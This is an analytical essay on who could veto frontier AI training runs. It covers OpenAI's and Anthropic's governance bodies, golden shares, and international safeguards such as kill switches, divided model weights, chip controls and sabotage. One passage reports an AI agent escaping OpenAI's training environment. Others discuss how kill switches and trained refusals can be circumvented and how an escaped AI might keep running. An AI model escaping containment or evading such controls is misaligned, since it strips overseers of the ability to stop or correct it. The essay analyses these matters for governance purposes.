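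Outsiders cannot judge how well the committee works. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had made the model safer, but he would not say whether it had ever done so. The clearest known halt at OpenAI was the company's own decision. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This shows that OpenAI can stop a training run when its leaders agree that it should, but a veto matters in cases where they do not agree.

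### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders added a trust because they thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. That status allows directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they could choose grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised money.

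Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 17 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. Under the terms in the filing, the trust can now elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up most of the board. The trust's stock carries no dividends and no vote on other shareholder matters.

Four people served as trustees in late October, with one seat empty, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

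- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. The first trustees, in 2023, included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who left the next year for a government post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because trustees who can tell when a company is badly run might still struggle to recognise a dangerous training run.

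Anthropic's trustees could not directly stop a training run. They choose directors and give advice, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide what to train. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's October filing rules out any trust authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, overstates the trust's formal power when it describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

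To stop a training run they believed was too dangerous, Anthropic's trustees would first have to know about it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post written before the share sale, reports that Anthropic must warn the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The post's examples do not include starting a training run. The trustees would then have to persuade their directors to oppose the run, or replace them with people who would. The new majority would have to instruct Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to stop, and perhaps dismiss him if he refused. Anthropic's employees might then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

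All this could take weeks, but a large training run also takes weeks or months, so the trust might still act in time if it learned of the plan early. It would have less chance of stopping a sudden release.

The trust has a majority on the board only if it fills its seats. In early October, Anthropic's board had seven seats. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those had been empty since May. The directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan for the trust, Dario and Daniela Amodei for the ordinary shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi for the investors who held preferred stock. If the three trust directors had voted together against the other three, the chief executive would normally have broken the tie, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted management until the trust filled the empty seat.

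| Body | Power over directors | Power over a release | Power over a training run | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all of them and can remove them | Through its safety committee | By replacing directors | Under the old structure, its board fired Altman in 2023 and then reinstated him |
| OpenAI's safety committee | None | Can halt it | Can require safeguards; no express power to forbid a run | Undisclosed |
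| Anthropic's trust | Elects and removes a majority | By replacing directors | By replacing directors | Has elected directors; no publicly known removal or refusal |

The trust has used its power to appoint directors, and Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board as its choice in April 2026. In October, he and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee. But when Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, Amodei announced the decision and presented it as the company's own. The trustees may have influenced it privately, but a veto that nobody has seen used is hard to distinguish from advice and gives a developer's rivals little reason to slow down.

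### Who can change the trust

Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a failsafe against the trustees. Anthropic has explained that the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power over the board. The company defended the rule by saying that the trust was an experiment and could go wrong.

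*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a supermajority of shareholders could override the trustees, and that the power to enforce the trust's terms belongs to the company and to groups of long-standing shareholders. If the supermajority threshold were low enough for a few large investors to reach, the trustees could use their power only as long as those investors allowed it.

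The charter appeared to offer better protection, because the version in force in early October required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of stock, to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock. loops infers that any way to get rid of the trust without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point. A strict charter gives little protection if a second document allows what the charter forbids.

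The share sale changes who could use the failsafe. Immediately before the sale, Anthropic's seven co-founders would receive a single Class F share through a company they own together. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Public shareholders have the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google are among the main holders of another class, which carries a vote only where the law requires one.

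If the failsafe needed two thirds of these general votes, the founders would have 50.1% and need another 16.6 points, or about a third of the public's votes. With a threshold of 85%, they would need about 70% of the public's votes. Investors could not meet either threshold without the founders, even if they all agreed. On this assumption, the founders could protect the trust from investors, but the trust would have much less protection from the founders.

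The actual rule also seems to involve employees, who would receive their own class of stock with votes on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the people the trustees are supposed to restrain could remove that restraint without any outside investor's consent. They would still need broad agreement inside the company, which might be hard to get if many employees shared the trustees' worries. But OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, when a pending sale of employee shares gave them a financial reason to do so.

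The founders and the trust's directors can block each other's ordinary changes to the charter. Delaware law generally requires the board to approve an amendment before the shareholders vote on it, so an amendment needs the support of both the trust's majority on the board and the founders. The trust can also replace directors who give in too easily. This mutual veto is probably the most useful part of Anthropic's structure, provided nobody can use the failsafe to end it.

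Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F votes. If a majority cannot agree, the votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, which in effect lets investors decide. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the trust would still elect most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. The trust's position may therefore become stronger as the founders leave, but perhaps many years after the most important decisions about superintelligence.

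KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October, adds that Anthropic has planned for the loss of the trust's share. If the share passed to a holder with no duty to benefit humanity, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public purpose, but directors chosen by that holder would interpret it.

### Pressure from investors

A charter can keep votes away from investors, but a frontier developer spends so much that it still needs their money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets under agreements Anthropic disclosed with its October filing. A long halt to training could cause Anthropic to miss such a target, so Google could make the halt expensive without having a vote.

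The company's promised spending on computing, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, also adds to the pressure. That is about 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion. It can afford these commitments only if it grows quickly, and it told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its research. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would not unilaterally adopt most of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, because it wants the whole industry to be bound. A trustee who wanted to stop a training run would have to accept that stopping might ruin the company.

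The strongest reason to doubt a veto inside one company is that a trust can halt only its own developer while the others carry on. The trustees may therefore decide that a careful company in the lead is better than a careless one. They might be right, but the same argument would be available before every training run, so a trust that accepted it once would have trouble ever vetoing one.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the public listing to put increasing strain on the structure. The founders' 50.1% should at least prevent a hostile takeover or a shareholder revolt. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in the filing that holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Those shareholders could still put pressure on the founders by selling, because a falling share price would reduce what employees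 earn and make it harder to raise money.

When an entrenched board becomes too costly, an owner may find a way around it, as Unilever did with Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in territories occupied by Israel. Fortune reports that several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the directors were free to act however badly it hurt Unilever, which could not easily remove them. The next year, Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, though the independent directors kept their seats. An AI company might similarly move its most valuable work to a subsidiary or partner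 that its public-interest body did not control, unless the charter also covered such transfers.

### Trustees who agree too easily

Even if investors never abolish a trust, it won't restrain the company if its members never refuse anything. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Fontaine's appointment. The company has no published right to reject a candidate, but consultation gives it a chance to favour people who trust its judgement. Trustees also serve one-year terms, so if a majority decides who continues, a trustee who kept demanding a halt could lose their seat within a year.

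Trustees also depend on Anthropic for information. A part-time trustee cannot tell from a summary whether a model hid something during its safety tests. Some critics have suggested that the trust hire its own staff, including a safety specialist Anthropic could not dismiss. This would cost very little compared with a training run and would make a well-founded refusal much more likely.

The trustees have no external standard by which anyone could judge that they had failed. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and assesses the company's progress towards them. The report closes with a commentary by the trust, but Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment. Experts interviewed by ABC News likewise object that the charter lets the company decide how to measure its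 benefit to humanity. A charter that named specific conditions for stopping a training run would give the trustees something definite to enforce.

Supporters can fairly answer that trustees with public reputations to protect may be harder to capture than officials or employees. Anthropic (2026) described Bernanke and his colleagues as independent of both management and investors. Governments would notice if a former head of the Federal Reserve resigned in protest. That gives the trustees real influence, but a resignation would not by itself block a decision.

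### A host government's orders and the golden share

A company's charter cannot exempt it from the law of the country where it operates. If Congress prohibited a training run, a trust or foundation could not authorize it. The case is harder when a government wants a company to do something that its public-interest body would refuse.

Early in 2026, the US Defense Department demanded fewer limits on its use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Its refusal shows that a company can resist its host government, at least for a while and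 with serious consequences. But Anthropic's executives made that decision, and they could have agreed to the demand without permission from the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A government can also hold a golden share, a single share that gives it a veto under the company's charter over named decisions. Britain used such shares in the 1980s to keep some control over the companies it privatised. In June 2025 the Trump administration obtained one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the government appoint one director and block decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or closing certain plants early. While Trump is president, he or someone he names holds the veto.

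The administration used this power within three months. US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. According to press reports in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and US Steel reversed its decision. The government achieved this by threatening to refuse consent, without having to replace a director or win a vote.

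A similar share in an AI company could give its holder a veto over the most important decision, whether to begin a large training run. The charter might forbid any run above 10²⁷ FLOP without the shareholder's written consent. That would be a far more direct veto than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's charter, and it would apply before a dangerous model existed. The company would have to agree to it, but US Steel agreed because its sale needed government approval, and AI developers need permits, contracts and export licences from governments.

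Whom the veto protected would then depend on who held the share. If the American president held it, the share would add to the administration's existing power over AI companies and carry the same danger of domination, with even less oversight than under a licensing law. The US Steel share came from a negotiated deal, and Congress set no standard for its use. If an allied council or a public trust held the share instead, foreigners or the public would get a veto that an American court might enforce under company law. The US government could still forbid this on national security grounds.

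An example closer to AI is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and a large AI developer. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of its main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. One director cannot block a majority vote alone, but the state's influence over a Chinese company depends little on board votes. An ordinary stake may give a government less control than either kind of special share. In August 2025 the United States agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but it took no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters.

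### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, published in 2025, would give people around the world a stake in AGI through ordinary shares. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, and individuals, funds and governments everywhere could invest in them. Foreign investors would share in the profits, and a government that owned part of the leading company would have less reason to sabotage it or start a rival project. The model needs no new international organisation, so it could begin much sooner than the "Intelsat for AGI" plan.

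In an online discussion of the paper, a defender of the model identified two veto points. The company can decline to develop or deploy a system it considers too risky, and the host government can forbid a system that fails its standards. A government-run project would have only one veto point, because the same authority would build the system and judge it. The defender added that a government could watch for attempts by the company to seize power, and that a company might notice if a government tried to do so.

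Two veto points are better than one only if they are independent. A president who can threaten a company's contracts or delay its next model can often get the company to agree, and a golden share would make this easier. The company could also capture the regulator. In either case, one set of people would control both decisions.

Foreign shareholders have neither veto. Under Anthropic's plans for its share sale, the founders would hold a majority of the votes, so a foreign government could not outvote them however many public shares it bought. At the company's expected value of $1.5 trillion, a 1% stake would cost about $15 billion and would entitle the buyer to vote at meetings and receive a share of any dividends. Even with ordinary voting shares, a block large enough to matter would probably need approval from the American officials who review foreign investment for national security.

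So Bostrom's model would spread the wealth from AGI much more widely than the power to stop it. The model would do little about loss of control, since owning shares in a company would not protect people from being killed by its AI. It may do more against domination, because a company with millions of foreign owners would face lawsuits and bad publicity if it cheated them. But those owners would depend on the host country's courts, and a government that had used AGI to dominate everyone else could ignore their claims.

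One participant in the discussion thought it unfair to reward founders and early investors who, in his view, had increased the risk of extinction. The model's defender replied that governments could keep the model and tax very large fortunes more heavily. Another participant, from MIRI's governance team, disputed that there are only two veto points and suggested that every nuclear-armed country also has a veto. That kind of veto depends on the ability to retaliate, so a charter cannot grant or remove it.

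### OpenAI's pledge to limit superintelligence

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, argues that the wish to keep people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would bind every developer, including OpenAI, and would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

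The post does not say who would judge the safeguards. Constantin notes that it also leaves out where the first limit should be and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI could therefore set the threshold, run the tests and decide that it had passed. If someone other than the developer judged the safeguards, the thresholds would work like the approval rules in MIRI's draft. Development would stop by default at each threshold, and the judge could refuse permission to continue.

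The measure OpenAI suggested, perplexity, also has problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Developers can calculate the score with little computation, and it usually improves with larger training runs.

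Later training and longer computation before each answer can make a model far better at science or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous. Perplexity scores also depend on which text the test uses and how the model divides it into pieces, so developers would have to agree on a common method before they could compare scores. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern but much harder to quantify.

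Downes (2026) calls the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI accepted in writing that it would be better never to build superintelligence than to lose control of it, and critics can now hold its leaders to that. The company also sensibly argued that shared rules are needed because a developer that stops alone falls behind. It said its own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

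Still, a company can withdraw its own pledge. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In the same document, it reserves the right to change its principles and promises only to be open about when, how and why it does.

OpenAI could make part of its pledge binding without waiting for its rivals or Congress. Its charter could bar any training run expected to cross the first threshold unless the foundation's safety committee approves, and require the consent of both attorneys general to change that rule. The committee would still need members who do not sit on the company's board, and enough staff to check the company's tests independently.

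## How a veto could be defended against the leading party

Although courts can enforce a company's charter, no court could make a superpower give up a decisive advantage. A veto over the leading party will therefore last only as long as that party expects to do better by respecting it than by breaking it.

### When a leader would keep its promise

Suppose the United States is ahead and an allied council refuses its next training run. If the United States complies, it gets a payoff s from continued cooperation. If it goes ahead anyway, there is a chance q that others stop it, in which case it pays a penalty C and wins nothing. Otherwise it wins a prize W. The United States honours the veto if

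s ≥ (1 − q)W − qC

Solving for q gives the smallest chance of being stopped that is enough to deter it, (W − s) / (W + C).

| Situation | s | W | C | Smallest sufficient q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| The prize triples | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 62.5% |
| The prize triples and the penalty rises to match | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 25% |
| The prize triples and the penalty disappears | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 83% |
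| The prize and the gains from cooperation both triple | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 37.5% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the value of dominating the world, but the protection a veto needs does grow as AI becomes more valuable. A safeguard that holds while AI is worth as much as a large industry may fail once AI could bring military supremacy. Giving the leader a larger share of the gains also helps protect the veto, which is one argument for the generous American stake in the "Intelsat for AGI" plan.

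The penalty for overriding a veto is likely to shrink as the gains from overriding it grow. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the power shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sanctions that look heavy today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant country might no longer need to deal with them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival either.

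A leader also cannot prove its good faith simply by spending money. Money it spends whether or not it later defects is subtracted from both sides of the inequality, so its incentive to defect doesn't change. An ambitious government would gladly spend the money to keep its rivals calm until it was strong enough to defect.

The values of s and W also depend on who is in office. A president who doesn't want to dominate anyone has little to gain from defecting, but the next president may have other aims. Allies should therefore design safeguards for a more ambitious government than the one that signs the agreement.

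Nuclear deterrence avoids part of this problem because a state can still retaliate after a first strike. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a state that had an even chance of destroying its rival's arsenal and faced no other losses would attack only if the prize were at least as large as the damage from retaliation. The model assumes that a country facing a rival with AGI cannot threaten such retaliation. *Agreements Have a Clock* likewise treats a late breakout as final, with no punishment possible afterwards. If these assumptions are right, others must stop the leader before it has AGI, or rely on something that works without depending on their strength.

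Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about the real world, where nobody knows whether AI can give one country such an advantage. A rival that doubts this is possible needs less reassurance to refrain from attacking. But this does more to prevent a war than to preserve a veto, because a government that decides not to attack may still be unable to stop a training run.

The proposed safeguards differ in when they work and who could use them.

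| Safeguard | Before or after the leader has AGI | Who could use it | Does it exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switches in shared data centres | Before; afterwards only if the AI cannot run elsewhere | Leaders of the founding countries | No |
| Divided model weights | Before or after, while the weights stay encrypted | Any four of the nine founders, by refusing | The method does; no governments share a frontier model this way |
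| Chips and lithography | Mostly before | Countries in the supply chain | Yes, though mainly as a tool against China |
| Inspection and chip tracking | Before | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Partly; no country lets a rival inspect its frontier training |
| Limits enforced by chips | Before, and perhaps after | Whoever must approve the chips' licences | No |
| An AI loyal to no single country | After | Nobody has to act if the AI refuses | Only as an idea for a treaty |
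| Sabotage | Before | States with strong cyber or military forces | The means do; agreed rules do not |

### Kill switches in shared data centres

Forethought's project would put half of its computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. All nine founding governments would have access to the kill switches, which are meant to guard against an American takeover.

The plan does not specify whether one founder alone could shut everything down. If so, New Zealand's prime minister could stop the whole project, but so could a hacker who broke into any one of the nine switches. If each switch had a 2% chance per year of going off through error or attack, the project would have about a one in six chance of an unintended shutdown each year. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce that risk but make it harder to shut the project down in a real emergency.

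The larger weakness is that a switch in Ottawa can't shut down a data centre in Texas once someone there cuts the connection. The design would be more robust if the data centre needed a regular signal from the other founders to keep running, because cutting the connection would then shut it down. American engineers might still fake the signal or remove the device that checks it.

Switching off the electricity grid would be a poor substitute. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that even American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could move to smaller sites that are harder to find. Colgan and colleagues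 criticise current American proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The same criticism applies to many proposals for an international veto.

In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says the United States might not accept the switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the eight allies divided their half equally, each could destroy about 6% of the project's computing power. Together they could destroy half, so a training run on the rest would take about twice as long. The United States could make up the loss with chips from outside the project, since it already has most of the world's AI computing power.

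Chips abroad can also serve as a deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This raises the penalty C as well as the chance of stopping the leader. However, the deposit would have to grow with the value of AI, and a strong enough leader might take the chips back by force. The host could reduce that danger by destroying the chips at the first sign of a violation, which would force the leader to attack the host at the same time as its main target.

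### Model weights that need six founders

Forethought's plan would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed. MacAskill mentions Shamir's secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In practice, the project would probably divide the key, which is much smaller than the weights:

1. A computer encrypts the weights with a long random number, the key. Without the key, the file is useless.
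2. The computer draws a random curve that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the value of the key.
3. It gives each founder a different point on the curve, then erases the curve and the key.
4. When six founders combine their points, a computer can redraw the curve and read off the key.

A simpler version, in which two of three countries must agree, uses a straight line. If the key is 7, the line could be y = 7 + 3x, and the three countries would receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read the key where it crosses the y-axis. A country that has only (1, 10) learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the y-axis anywhere.

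To require six founders, the computer uses a more complicated curve that takes at least six points to determine. Real systems also use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so even five points reveal nothing about the key.

Any four founders could block decryption, as under the founders' two-thirds rule. If those four destroyed their points, nobody could read the stored copy again. The division would also make theft harder for outsiders, who would need the encrypted file and six points from six governments. This is valuable because companies may be unable to protect weights from a determined state without government help, according to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

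Weights are much harder to protect while in use. Ordinary AI chips have to work with decrypted weights, so once six founders agree to run a model, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy it. The other founders could refuse to decrypt the stored file again, but a leader who had copied the model would no longer need that file.

The weights are even harder to protect during training, because they change constantly and the chips need them in usable form for weeks or months. The company doing the training could save a copy before anybody encrypted the final version, so the new model would be least protected when it first became dangerous.

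Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside a sealed part of the hardware. This would make copying the model harder, although a government that had the chips in its own buildings could spend years trying to break the seal. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers avoid this problem in principle but are far too slow for a frontier model. Even with perfect protection, the leader could still train a replacement if it had the data, chips and knowledge. The divided key would then delay the leader only for as long as the new training run took.

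### Chips and lithography machines

Countries that supply the chip industry can already slow down the leading party. The Netherlands could refuse to sell ASML's lithography machines, Japan and Germany could withhold materials and components, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, may have the most leverage, but it would not be a founding member of the project Forethought proposes.

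Withholding supplies reduces the number of new chips the leader can get but leaves it with those it already has. By MIRI's figures, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would need less than four days to do as much computation as was used to train Grok 4. An embargo that began tomorrow would not stop a training run of that size. It would do more to limit the training of later models, which need many more chips, and the leader's ability to use its AI throughout the economy and the armed forces.

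An embargo could work faster if it covered spare parts and maintenance, because chip factories need both to keep their machines running. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But the United States could retaliate, and the Dutch government would have to expect serious damage to its own industry. American companies design most leading AI chips and much of the software for designing them, and ASML's factory in San Diego makes the light source for its most advanced machines.

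The United States is now the main user of this power, through export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. The controls give it some influence over how fast China can develop AI, but political leaders can loosen them or trade them away. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed President Trump over his dealings with China when he met President Xi in September 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that by November, Republicans were joining Democrats in promising to act on the controls. No country has used comparable controls to restrain American AI development.

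### Inspection and chip tracking

A state cannot respond to a forbidden training run it does not know about. Under MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members would search for existing chips using intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, supply-chain records and electricity-use data. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. MIRI hopes to develop tamper-resistant devices that could later replace some inspections.

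Congress is considering a more limited system in the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are, mainly to prevent smuggling to China. One option is for a chip to reply to a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. This reveals roughly where the chip is but not what it is computing.

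The main industry association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of the chip designer Nvidia had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November the bill was one of three chip-security measures that senators might add to the annual defence bill.

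Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March. On-site audits would be "periodic" instead of random, so a smuggler who knew the date could move chips back into place. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

A more basic limitation is that the bill covers chips in foreign countries, so it would help the United States monitor computing power elsewhere but would not help anyone monitor American data centres. Allies who wanted to enforce a veto against the United States would need equivalent information about its computing power.

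Better information is useful only if it arrives in time to act on it. *Agreements Have a Clock* concludes that deterrence would need more monitoring when violations are detected later, because a cheater may then have less to lose. Inspectors would need to see preparations for a large run, since they could do little if they learned of it afterwards.

### Chips that enforce the limits

Chips could also enforce an agreement themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines attaching secure devices to AI chips to check each task against agreed rules. Devices that only verified compliance would leave other countries to respond to a violation, but devices that enforced the rules would block the forbidden task, even on a chip smuggled into a secret data centre.

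The simplest mutual veto would use operating licences. The United States and China might both have to sign a new digital licence for every large group of chips. If China refused to renew the American licences, the American chips would stop working when their current licences expired, and the United States could do the same to China. Because the chips would stop by default, either country could enforce its veto without launching an attack or persuading a council to impose penalties.

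The licences would have to be short. A week would be too long if the leader had enough chips to finish a forbidden training run in four days. Shorter licences would leave less time to cheat but make it more likely that a technical fault shut down hospitals and businesses along with AI laboratories.

A narrower veto would apply only to training runs that went beyond existing models, not to everyday uses. The devices would then have to detect such a run even if the developer disguised it or split it into parts. They could also prevent weights from moving to unapproved chips, which would partly close the gap in Forethought's divided-weights scheme.

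None of this technology is ready, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might take "several years" to develop. Millions of ordinary chips are already in use, and the parties to the agreement would have to replace, modify or monitor them. China would also have to trust that an American chip designer had not left a secret way around the limits, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

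If these problems were solved, hardware limits might survive the arrival of AGI better than a threat of sanctions, because they don't depend on the other parties remaining strong. But a leader with AGI could use it to find flaws in the devices or to design new chips without the devices. The leader could also make better use of the computing power it was allowed. A limit on the size of each training run would not stop a country with many chips from using them to search for more efficient methods.

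### An AI loyal to no single country

Forethought's draft treaty would keep the project's AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If an American president ordered the AI to disable the other founders' kill switches, it would refuse. This safeguard makes defecting less rewarding instead of adding a penalty, because a leader gains much less from seizing an AI that won't help it dominate others. It is also the only safeguard on the list that might get stronger as the AI becomes more capable.

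Patell and Guest discuss a similar rule that would require American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They think that writing it into the documents that govern AI behaviour would be a useful signal, especially if the government published any changes and restricted access to versions without the rule. Turning the signal into a guarantee would be much harder, for several reasons:

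- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse certain requests reliably.
- Anyone with access to the weights can often remove a trained refusal cheaply.
- Other countries would have to verify both that the known systems followed the rule and that no secret system existed without it.
- The AI would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the rule.

The last condition would also make the AI harder to correct if its rules turned out to be wrong. Tom Davidson's proposal for a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries has the same drawback.

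An AI might also strengthen one country without disobeying the rule. Suppose it helped American scientists design a nearly perfect missile defence. The armed forces could then use it to threaten a nuclear-armed rival without the AI's further cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that ruling out such inventions in the long term would require monitoring a country's entire research system.

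One response would be to restrict the weapons. Patell and Guest revive the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, but these locks restrain individual officers, not the government that owns the weapons.

A rule against loyalty to any one country would still allow the AI to be loyal to a group of nine, which would not protect anyone outside the group. Within the group, the founders would have to settle whose orders the AI should follow when they disagree. The project could train the AI to accept a change to its basic instructions only if six founders had digitally signed it. This would extend the founders' veto into the period after AGI, if the AI actually followed its instructions.

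### Sabotage as an unofficial veto

A rival with no formal say over the leader's project can still threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state might begin with covert interference in training runs and move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. If both the United States and China expected this, each would avoid projects the other considered intolerable.

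Each country would in effect have a veto over the other's most dangerous projects without any treaty. New Zealand would have no such veto, because it probably could not carry out the threat to attack. Projects would also be allowed by default, since the leader could continue until a rival noticed and decided to attack.

States have sabotaged dangerous technologies before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. According to the paper, mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it.

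Both conditions are doubtful. One suggested red line is fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this would come very late, perhaps too late for a rival to respond. AI already does part of the research, and its share could grow gradually, with no obvious point at which a rival should attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that states will struggle to observe each other's progress. They might miss a breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm.

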